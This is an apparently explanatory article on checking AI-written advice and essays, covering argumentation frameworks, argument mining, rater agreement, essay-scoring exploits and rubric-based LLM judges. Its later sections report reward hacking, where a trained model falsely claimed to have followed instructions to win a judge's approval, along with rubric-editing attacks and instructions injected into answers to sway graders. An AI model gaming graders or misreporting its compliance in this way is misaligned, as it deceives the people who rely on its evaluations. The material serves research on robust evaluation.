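Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. One reason this problem is hard is that there can be very many preferred extensions. Ten separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferred extensions, because each extension contains one argument from every pair. An admissible set containing the argument is enough to certify a yes answer to the credulous question, because every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. A small program can check that a set is admissible.

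If no chain of attacks leads back to where it started, the grounded extension is the only preferred extension, and all three questions are easy to answer. Even if one does, a letter with a dozen arguments has only 4,096 sets of arguments to try, so computing time will rarely stop a clinic from checking a letter.

### Building arguments from rules

Dung's theory doesn't explain why B attacks A. ASPIC+, the framework that Modgil and Prakken present, derives attacks from the contents of the arguments. It has strict rules (→), whose conclusion must be true if the premises are, and defeasible rules (⇒), which only create a presumption. Argument A might look like this:

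*INR is 3.8, top of range is 3 → INR is above range*

*INR is above range, patient has had nosebleeds ⇒ patient should skip a dose*

The author of the framework also marks each premise as an axiom, which nobody may attack, or as an ordinary premise, which may turn out to be false. An opponent can then attack A in three ways:

| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | The laboratory mixed up two samples, so her INR wasn't 3.8. |
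| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | Skipping a dose raises her risk of a stroke, so she should not skip one. |
| Undercutting | The use of a defeasible rule | Both nosebleeds followed a knock on the nose, so they are no reason to change her dose. |

Nobody can attack a strict step, because anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion.

The case of the patient who cut himself shaving is an example of an undercutting attack. In ASPIC+, nobody has to rewrite the rule to exclude him, because the exception is a separate argument that matters only if someone makes it. Alternatively, we could use classical logic, add the premise that circumstances are normal, and attack that premise. Modgil and Prakken prefer defeasible rules partly because people do jump to conclusions and then argue about them.

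ASPIC+ also determines the direction of each attack. A and B rebut each other because their conclusions are contradictory and both come from defeasible rules. C undercuts B.

### Where do preferences come from?

A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the argument it targets is ranked above the attacking argument, but an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. So without C, a doctor who ranks B above A gets the grounded extension {B}, one who ranks A above B gets {A}, and one who ranks neither above the other gets the empty set.

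ASPIC+ leaves the ranking to the user. One can rank the individual rules and premises and calculate the strength of whole arguments from that, but there is more than one way to do the calculation. Modgil and Prakken illustrate this with a professor who snores in a university library:

- Snoring is misbehaviour, and people who misbehave may be denied access.
- Professors may not be denied access.

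Suppose the rule about misbehaviour and access ranks highest, the rule about professors comes next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour ranks lowest. Suppose also that we are less sure the man snores than that he is a professor. The last-link method compares only the final defeasible rule in each argument, so the man has to leave. The weakest-link method compares the weakest parts of the arguments, so he can stay.

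Some researchers think the last-link method is right in this case because the conflict is between two rules about access. But another pair of arguments has the same structure. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots usually like whisky, but people who love fitness usually don't. Here the weakest-link method seems better, since doubt about an early step ought to weaken the conclusion. A program can't choose between the methods from the form of the arguments alone. Someone has to know whether the rules are norms or generalizations about the world. Medical advice contains both. "Patients with a high INR bleed more easily" is a generalization, while "patients who are bleeding should skip a dose" is a norm.

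### Do people find the same attacks?

Someone also has to extract the arguments and attacks from ordinary prose, which researchers call argument mining. People agree fairly well on which sentences make claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 60 sentences from scientific papers made a claim, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.80 out of 1. Agreement fell to 0.46 when annotators had to name the relation that a claim asserted between two things. For a sentence in which one kind of information "complements well with" another, three annotators chose three different relations.

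In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts agree on whether one argument attacks another. Experts in EU politics labeled 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. They chose the same label 76.6% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models tested, matched the final label for 74% of pairs.

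It is easier to tell which side of a question an argument is on. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on a collection where every argument was for or against a thesis, and 78.0% of the time on one where some sentences were not arguments. The model had trouble with implicit criticism, which is common in polite writing, and its answers depended on the wording of the prompt.

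Drawing a whole graph is harder. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks an LLM for the conclusion, then for the arguments that support or attack it, then for the arguments that bear on those. The system was scored on how well it found the links, using F1, which falls when a system misses links or invents them. Even when the researchers supplied the claims and premises, it scored 51.5 out of 100 on medical abstracts and 22.9 on student essays. Yet two annotators who compared its graphs of 42 short textbook arguments with the original texts rated them 2.92 out of 3 for faithfulness on average. Some of the difference is because the textbook arguments are much shorter than the essays. Another likely reason is that readers will accept a graph they would not have drawn themselves.

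Software doesn't produce one consistent graph either. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their graphs varied considerably from run to run. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of extracting relations with an LLM. For the same debates, one method classified 45.6% of possible relations as attacks and the other classified 32.6%.

The best models are now stronger than any of these, and they may find attacks more reliably. But as long as experts disagree about a quarter of the pairs, a better match with one set of labels won't show that a graph is correct. Errors also add up across pairs. If a model labels 74% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three pairs among A, B and C right only about 41% of the time (0.74³).

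### Which mistakes change the verdict?

Some mistakes are harmless. Suppose everyone agrees that B attacks A, but readers disagree about whether A attacks B and whether C does. There are four possible graphs:

| Does C attack B? | Does A attack B? | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | {A, C} |
| Yes | Yes | {A, C} |
| No | No | {B, C} |
| No | Yes | {C} |

The checker accepts the advice to skip a dose in the top two rows but not in the other two. The doctor can therefore ignore the dispute about A's attack on B and focus on whether one skipped dose leaves enough protection. In *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues study acceptance when parts of the graph are uncertain in this way. Trying every possibility soon takes a lot of computation, because each uncertain attack doubles the number of graphs.

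The checker can certify only that A is in the grounded extension of a particular graph, given a particular ranking. It assumes that the graph and the ranking are correct and that no argument is missing. The last assumption may be the most serious weakness for checking AI-written text. If the graph comes only from an essay that mentions no objections, it contains no attacks, so the empty set defends every argument and the checker accepts them all. An LLM could therefore pass by writing a one-sided essay, much as an empty summary passes a test of faithfulness.

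When a text has a source, a program can look for missing objections by comparing the argument graphs of the two. Cunningham and colleagues did this for parliamentary debates and their AI-written summaries. They gave each proposal in a debate a strength from 0 to 1, which starts at 0.5, rises with support and falls with attacks. A proposal to continue a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, so opposition slightly outweighed support. In a summary by Claude Haiku, its strength was 0.89, because the summary had three arguments for the proposal and only one against. In Claude Sonnet's summary, which included six objections, its strength was 0.54.

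Across two debates, none of the four summaries put more than 53% of the proposals on the same side of 0.5 as the debate did. That measure counts even a small move across 0.5, like the one from 0.47 to 0.54, as a failure. The graphs are also unreliable, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which drew them, labeled only 68% of the test pairs correctly. A large gap like the one between 0.47 and 0.89 is still a good reason to check the debate for objections that the summary left out. There is no debate to check for Ms A's dose, so someone has to think of D.

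## Do expert readers agree on whether an essay or a piece of advice is good?

A specification could define a good text as one that an expert would approve. An expert might notice a missing objection, which wouldn't appear in a graph of the text's own arguments. But this definition would work only if experts agreed closely enough that it made little difference which one read the text.

### Fifty-three readers, 300 papers

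Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961). The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. These figures exaggerate how far apart two typical readers were, because with 53 readers, a few unusual ones can spread a paper's grades across most of the scale. The median correlation between readers is more informative. It was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two readers' grades rise and fall exactly together. Squaring it gives about 0.10, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation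 in another's.

The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers who tended to favor the same papers, and found five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A thoughtful essay full of spelling mistakes might do well with the first school and badly with the second. The schools accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of all the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' preferences.

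The readers also agreed substantially about which papers were better. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found the same with 20 readers and 38 essays. They also found three weak schools of thought among the readers, which may have been due to chance.

Because of this common core, a large panel can be consistent even when its members aren't. If the correlation between any two readers is r, the average grades of two similar panels of n readers should have a correlation of:

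*nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).*

With r = 0.31 and n = 53, the reliability of the average grade is about 0.96, so another 53 similar readers would give each essay nearly the same average. But a panel with more readers from the mechanics school would give a different average.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors independently decide whether to approve 100 chatbot answers:

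| | Doctor 2 approves | Doctor 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 approves | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor 1 rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Each doctor approves 80% of the answers. If they did so at random, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes the expected agreement pₑ 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

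*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.38.*

If each doctor had approved half the answers and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when bad texts are rare. In Li, Wu and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, experts rated 92.9% of a set of summaries acceptable for fluency. A judge that approved every summary would agree with the experts on 92.9% of them but have a kappa of 0.

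Researchers usually measure agreement on grades with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing programs generally consider a weighted kappa between machine and human scores acceptable above 0.70 and strong above 0.80.

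### What training and shared scales change

Large examinations train their readers and give them a common scale. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates agreement between trained raters on two public collections of essays. Weighted kappa averages 0.754 on ASAP, a collection of student essays on eight set tasks, and 0.501 on ELLIPSE, where raters scored English learners' essays separately for traits such as cohesion and grammar. Both figures are well above the 0.31 from 1961, but the essays and readers also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

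Training does not remove the disagreement either. In Estonia's national school-leaving examination, two experts independently grade each essay on the same scale, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of essays needed a third reader in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. More than half of the appeals in each year raised the student's score, but only about 1% of students appealed, presumably those with the strongest cases. The grading instructions for the country's trial exams leave room for taste, such as by asking whether a title is "captivating".

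Critics of this kind of grading worry more about what the scores measure than about whether readers agree. An examination board could get almost perfect agreement by telling readers to count only spelling mistakes, but the grades would no longer reflect the quality of the argument. Haswell quotes Bob Broad's charge that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing, and says critics blame the study for the rubrics that followed. Haswell had made similar criticisms but now partly defends Diederich, who meant his later grading scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences.

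Other critics object to holistic scoring, in which a reader gives an essay one overall grade. They argue that raters read hastily and let first impressions decide the grade, as Gardiner (2004) summarizes in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*. If the critics are right, two readers may agree only because both liked the opening paragraph.

### High marks for nonsense

Automated essay scoring programs can agree with human readers without understanding the essays. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that these programs measure proxies, countable features that tend to accompany good writing. E-rater, a program from the testing organization ETS, used long and rare words as a proxy for sophisticated vocabulary, and the number and length of an essay's sections as a proxy for organization. Its developers weighted the proxies to match human readers' scores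 as closely as possible on a large collection of essays.

Perelman compares the proxies to a wall of books in someone's house. The owner is probably well read, but anyone can buy books by the yard. To show that the proxies in essays can also be faked, he and three students built BABEL in 2014, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its essays included the claim that "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and 16 received e-rater's top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

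ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL essays, described in a patent by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Perelman objects that students couldn't run BABEL during an exam, but they can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch this. Two early neural networks also gave credit to a BABEL essay, scoring it 22 and 18 out of 30 in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020).

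Ordinary agreement figures wouldn't have exposed the problem, because few real students write like BABEL. A program can agree with people better than they agree with each other. On ELLIPSE, Uto trained a scorer whose weighted kappa with the average of two raters was 0.538, compared with 0.501 between the raters themselves. This is possible because averaging cancels some of each rater's errors, which makes the average easier to predict. Uto estimates that a perfect scorer, meaning one that always predicts an essay's true score, would reach 0.816. Uto defines the true score as the average score that the whole population of raters would give the essay. If those raters all overvalue long words, essays that use them will have true scores that are too high.

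### Do current models read better?

LLMs are much harder to fool with padding. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a GPT-5-based scorer from their employer, the testing company Acuity Insights. It gives scores from 1 to 5 to short answers about how to handle difficult situations. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, and restating the question made almost no difference. Off-topic answers lost many points. But adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28. The original answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not carry over to long essays.

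Agreement between models and human markers is weaker on university essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best weighted kappa that any model or combination of models achieved was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Including the university's full rubric in the prompt didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it made Gemini's worse.

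The models kept their marks close to the middle. On average, they gave about 12 points more than people did to assignments that people had marked below 50, and about 12 points fewer to those marked 70 or above. Even a perfect marker would show some of this pattern, because some of the highest marks go to essays that happened to get a generous reader. But the three models also tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their marks didn't help much, and agreement between them gives little extra reason to trust a mark.

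The models' combined marks were related to 20 of 33 surface features, such as vocabulary and readability, while human marks were related to only five. This suggests the models still reward style more than people do, although combining marks reduces noise, which makes such relationships easier to detect. Each assignment had only one human mark, so the study can't show how closely a second person would have matched the first. In earlier British studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge and just below it at the other two universities. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

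### Physicians and medical advice

For advice, the largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with AI-written responses. Physicians judged whether the responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one response paired with one criterion.

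The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met in 77.0% of judgments, so agreement by chance would be about 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and kappa is only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also divide up the variation in the verdicts:

| Source | Share of variation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
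| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The 2.4% means that replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% residual to noise in the physicians' judgments, but it also includes real differences between good and bad responses, because their model has no term for the individual case. The 81.8% therefore doesn't measure disagreement alone.

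Kappa gives a rough idea of how much. With two interchangeable graders, kappa is approximately the share of variation they have in common, which is about 36% here. The criterion accounts for 16 of those percentage points, so the other 20 or so must come from differences between responses that both physicians noticed. That leaves about 60 points of the residual for cases where the physicians judged the same response differently.

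The data can't show why the physicians disagreed. Exactly two physicians graded the response in 94.1% of cases, so a disagreement is nearly always one vote against one. If half of all physicians would always pass a certain response and the other half would always fail it, two picked at random would disagree half the time. They would disagree just as often if every physician were undecided and effectively tossed a coin, so a lasting difference of view can produce the same pattern of votes as noise.

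No HealthBench physician judged a case twice, so the data don't show whether their opinions are stable. More graders per case would show how evenly opinion is split, but testing stability would require asking the same physicians again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would be noise.

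### No right answer, or an incomplete question?

Readers may disagree this much because there is no fact about whether a text is good, and so nothing to specify. Or they may have had too little information about what they were judging and for whom.

HealthBench offers some evidence for the second. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the questions according to what made them uncertain:

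| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Gaps in the question make the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times as high, from 0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15 in the first row to 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39 in the last. If Ms A asks what would help her sore knee without mentioning that she takes warfarin, one physician may approve an answer that recommends ibuprofen, while another may fail it for not asking what else she takes. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should state that the evidence is unclear.

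But missing context explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also used different questions, rather than the same questions with and without the missing details, so other differences between them may have contributed. Each label applies to a whole question, so it might miss gaps that affect only one response or criterion. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that fuller questions would remove most of the disagreement.

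People can disagree about a fact because it is hard to see or because they are tired, so disagreement among expert readers doesn't prove that there is no fact about whether an essay is good. Pathologists reading breast biopsies agree only about 75% of the time, according to a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, even though whether a patient has cancer is a matter of fact.

The five schools from 1961 are better evidence that some disagreement is about values. A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about mechanics could agree on every strength and weakness of an essay and still give it different grades. Telling them what the essay is for might help, since mechanics should count for more in a spelling test and ideas should count for more in a philosophy prize. But if the purpose is to find "the best writers", they will probably still disagree until someone tells them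 how much each quality counts.

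## Can a rubric serve as a specification?

A rubric can tell graders which qualities to look for and how much each one counts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it formally. A rubric for a question x is a set of pairs (wⱼ, cⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the answer y meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

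*r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) ÷ Σ wⱼ.*

An exact test is a special case of a rubric, in which the only criterion is that the output equals a stored answer. A program can compute c for this criterion, and the score is 1 or 0. For most criteria about advice or essays, no program computes c, so an LLM judge supplies its value.

### Full marks for bad advice

Suppose a chatbot that knows Ms A takes warfarin answers her question about her sore knee: "Don't take ibuprofen, because it raises your risk of bleeding while you're on warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer, and an ice pack may help." Here is an invented rubric for the reply:

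| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises her risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes |
| Names a painkiller that is safer with warfarin | 5 | Yes |
| Tells her to report any bleeding to the clinic | 4 | No |
| Suggests a remedy that isn't a drug | 3 | Yes |
| Uses words that most patients know | 3 | Yes |

The reply scores 16/20, or 0.80. This one scores 20/20:

> "Ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding while you're on warfarin, so take paracetamol instead. Put ice on your knee, and tell the clinic about any bleeding. Stop your warfarin until the knee feels better."

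Stopping warfarin would leave Ms A without her protection against a stroke. The clinic could add a criterion that forbids this advice, but a reply that tells her to take paracetamol every hour could still get full marks.

The weights cause a different problem by letting a reply make up for a serious failure with several small successes. A reply that meets every criterion except the ibuprofen warning scores 15/20. A reply that gives the warning but uses jargon and suggests no other remedy scores 14/20, so the formula ranks the more dangerous reply higher.

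Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid this by dividing criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100. With H for the hard rules and P for the principles, the total is:

*S = Σ sᵢ (over H) + Σ sⱼ (over P) ÷ (101 × number of principles).*

The second term is always less than 1, so polish can't make up for breaking one more hard rule. If the clinic makes only the ibuprofen warning a hard rule, the reply without the warning always scores lower than a reply with it. The reply that advises stopping warfarin still gets full marks, because no rule mentions that advice.

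### Who writes the criteria?

Experts write the criteria for some rubrics, and the work is slow. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians helped write HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. It also reports that ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for AI-written research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human labor to produce about 2,600 criteria, or over an hour per criterion.

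LLMs can write rubrics much more cheaply than people can. Gunjal and colleagues gave an LLM about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, each with a reference answer. The LLM wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

A reference answer sometimes provides little guidance. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is the single sentence "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The LLM expanded this into seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work.

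### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used these rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to set their rewards. Compared with training on a judge's overall grades, this raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%, both in relative terms.

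A separate experiment compared sources of reward on 1,000 HealthBench questions that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall grade | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade after comparing the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| LLM-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| LLM-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
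| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The gains on HealthBench may be partly misleading, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers. A model could have improved its score by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini grades highly, even if they were no better. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, since its questions have fixed answers.

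The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, rather than from the weighted formula. In another test, removing the importance labels did no harm. The experiments therefore support giving a judge a list of things to consider, but are weaker evidence that the weighted share of criteria met measures quality.

### Can models tell which criteria matter?

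Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this with 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a label for which response people preferred. They deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, annotators wrote between two and ten yes/no criteria without seeing the responses. LLM judges then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric:

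| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Replacing the judge's own rubric with a human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points across the seven judges tested, and by about 27 for most. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where appearances are less misleading. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

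The LLMs' rubrics left out relevant criteria and included irrelevant ones. Rubrics generated by five methods covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria in them matched no human one. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Nobody can answer this without an interest rate, so the human-written rubric required the response to ask for it. The LLM's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate.

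Users often leave important requirements unstated. Chen and colleagues report that 39.4% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics cover things users expect but don't ask for.

### When a rubric is worse than none

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric. When it wrote a rubric from the question alone before judging, its accuracy fell to 42.9%.

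The result was different when GPT-4o saw eight sample responses before writing the rubric, which raised its accuracy to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues then improved the rubrics in several steps:

1. If more than two of the eight sample responses meet a criterion, an LLM splits it into narrower ones.
2. The program discards criteria that favor a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's.
3. An LLM removes criteria that largely repeat others.
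4. The program adjusts the weights so that related criteria don't count the same quality several times.

With these steps, accuracy reached 73.3%. The second step is a rough filter, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better response.

The last step matters because a long list can contain little independent information. Suppose each of m criteria favors the better response by μ on average, with variance σ², and any two criteria have a correlation of ρ. With equal weights, the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise is:

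*mμ² ÷ (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).*

Under Shen and colleagues' assumptions, the chance of choosing the wrong response is at most e raised to minus half this ratio. If the criteria are independent, ten of them have ten times the ratio of one. If ρ is 0.5, ten have only 1.8 times the ratio of one, and the ratio stays below twice that of one however many criteria are added.

The fall to 42.9% also reflects GPT-4o, a model from 2024, more than model-written rubrics in general. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models write rubrics from JudgeBench questions alone and used GPT-4.1-mini to apply them all. Accuracy was 61.5% with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 85.4% with those from GLM-5.1, a newer model. Many JudgeBench questions have definite answers, so a model that can solve them can put the answer into the rubric. This helps less with a request for advice about a sore knee, which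 has many acceptable answers.

### Applying the criteria

Judges can choose the wrong response even when they have a good rubric. With human-written rubrics, the best judges on RubricBench were right only about 85% of the time. One task was to write a screenplay featuring a real National Football League quarterback. A judge noted that both responses failed this requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to mistakes like this and partly to real ambiguity about which response is better.

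Verdicts can also depend on a criterion's wording. Suppose a reply tells Ms A only that "ibuprofen can interact with warfarin". A judge might accept this if the criterion is "warns about ibuprofen" but reject it if the criterion is "warns against ibuprofen". The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject area by up to 27.9%, while the judge's scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Other research in the survey found that verdicts changed even when a rewording kept the criterion's meaning.

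Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always fix this. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that agreement fell when an LLM elaborated on human-written rubrics. It also reports that attackers who put instructions to the grader inside an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across rubric-based graders.

### Training finds the gaps

When a rubric supplies the reward, training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they are good. It could therefore produce answers like the full-marks reply about stopping warfarin, which nobody is likely to write by accident. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model can do it by exploiting either the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions.

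Liu and Wang found a case of the first kind when they trained a model with an existing rubric-based judge, Rubric-ARM. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, 56 of the model's 541 responses explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. But the model followed every instruction on only 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%. The judge had read the responses without running any code, and the model had apparently learned to get higher scores from it by claiming compliance. Such claims would not affect a check done by a program that counts words.

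Comparing the judge with a stronger one can reveal its mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model to regrade responses every 20 training steps and tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues instead give a judge known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them. Neither approach finds a missing criterion if both judges use the same rubric.

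*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a missing criterion can matter. The researchers trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubric, the judges preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the old answers on 78.4%. The rubric therefore changed the verdict on at least 64% of prompts. The judges could be wrong without a rubric, but a difference this large suggests that the rubric omitted qualities they valued.

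### Attacking the rubric first

Yang and colleagues try to find the gaps before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps:

1. An LLM writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The verifier, which applies the rubric, confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another LLM revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.
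4. A reviewer checks that the revision addresses the defect without damaging the other criteria.

In a simple example, a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that correctly answers Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a check for that error. Given Ms A's rubric, a good attacker might write the reply that tells her to stop taking warfarin.

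On nine sets of response pairs, this method raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing an actual bad response, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when it just described possible defects. The number of criteria barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from longer lists. The revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training.

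The process stops after seven rounds, or after more than three in a row without an accepted revision. By then the attacker may no longer be finding new flaws, but a bad response could still get full marks. If either the attacker or the judge fails to identify stopping warfarin as dangerous, the gap will remain.

Writing a rubric from several points of view may help. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, then combine the lists. For a question about the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, a rubric from one point of view rewarded listing every company, while the combined rubric rewarded admitting that this was impractical. Across three benchmarks and five models, the combined rubrics were 3.1 to 16.4 points more accurate than the best alternative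 tested. But the same LLM writes all five lists, so they can share its blind spots.

### Would it be better to compare answers?

A clinic could ask experts which of two replies is better, without using criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in law. For each of 30 tasks, such as revising a contract clause, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts at three intended levels of quality. Practicing lawyers either scored a draft with an expert-written rubric or chose the better of two drafts.

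| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often a single judgment favored the better draft | 54.2% | 66.9% |

The comparisons also took less than half as long. The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer, because they combine many judgments. If the researchers spread the 1,530 comparisons evenly, each pair of drafts was compared about 17 times. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A success rate of 54.2% would rise to only about 64%.

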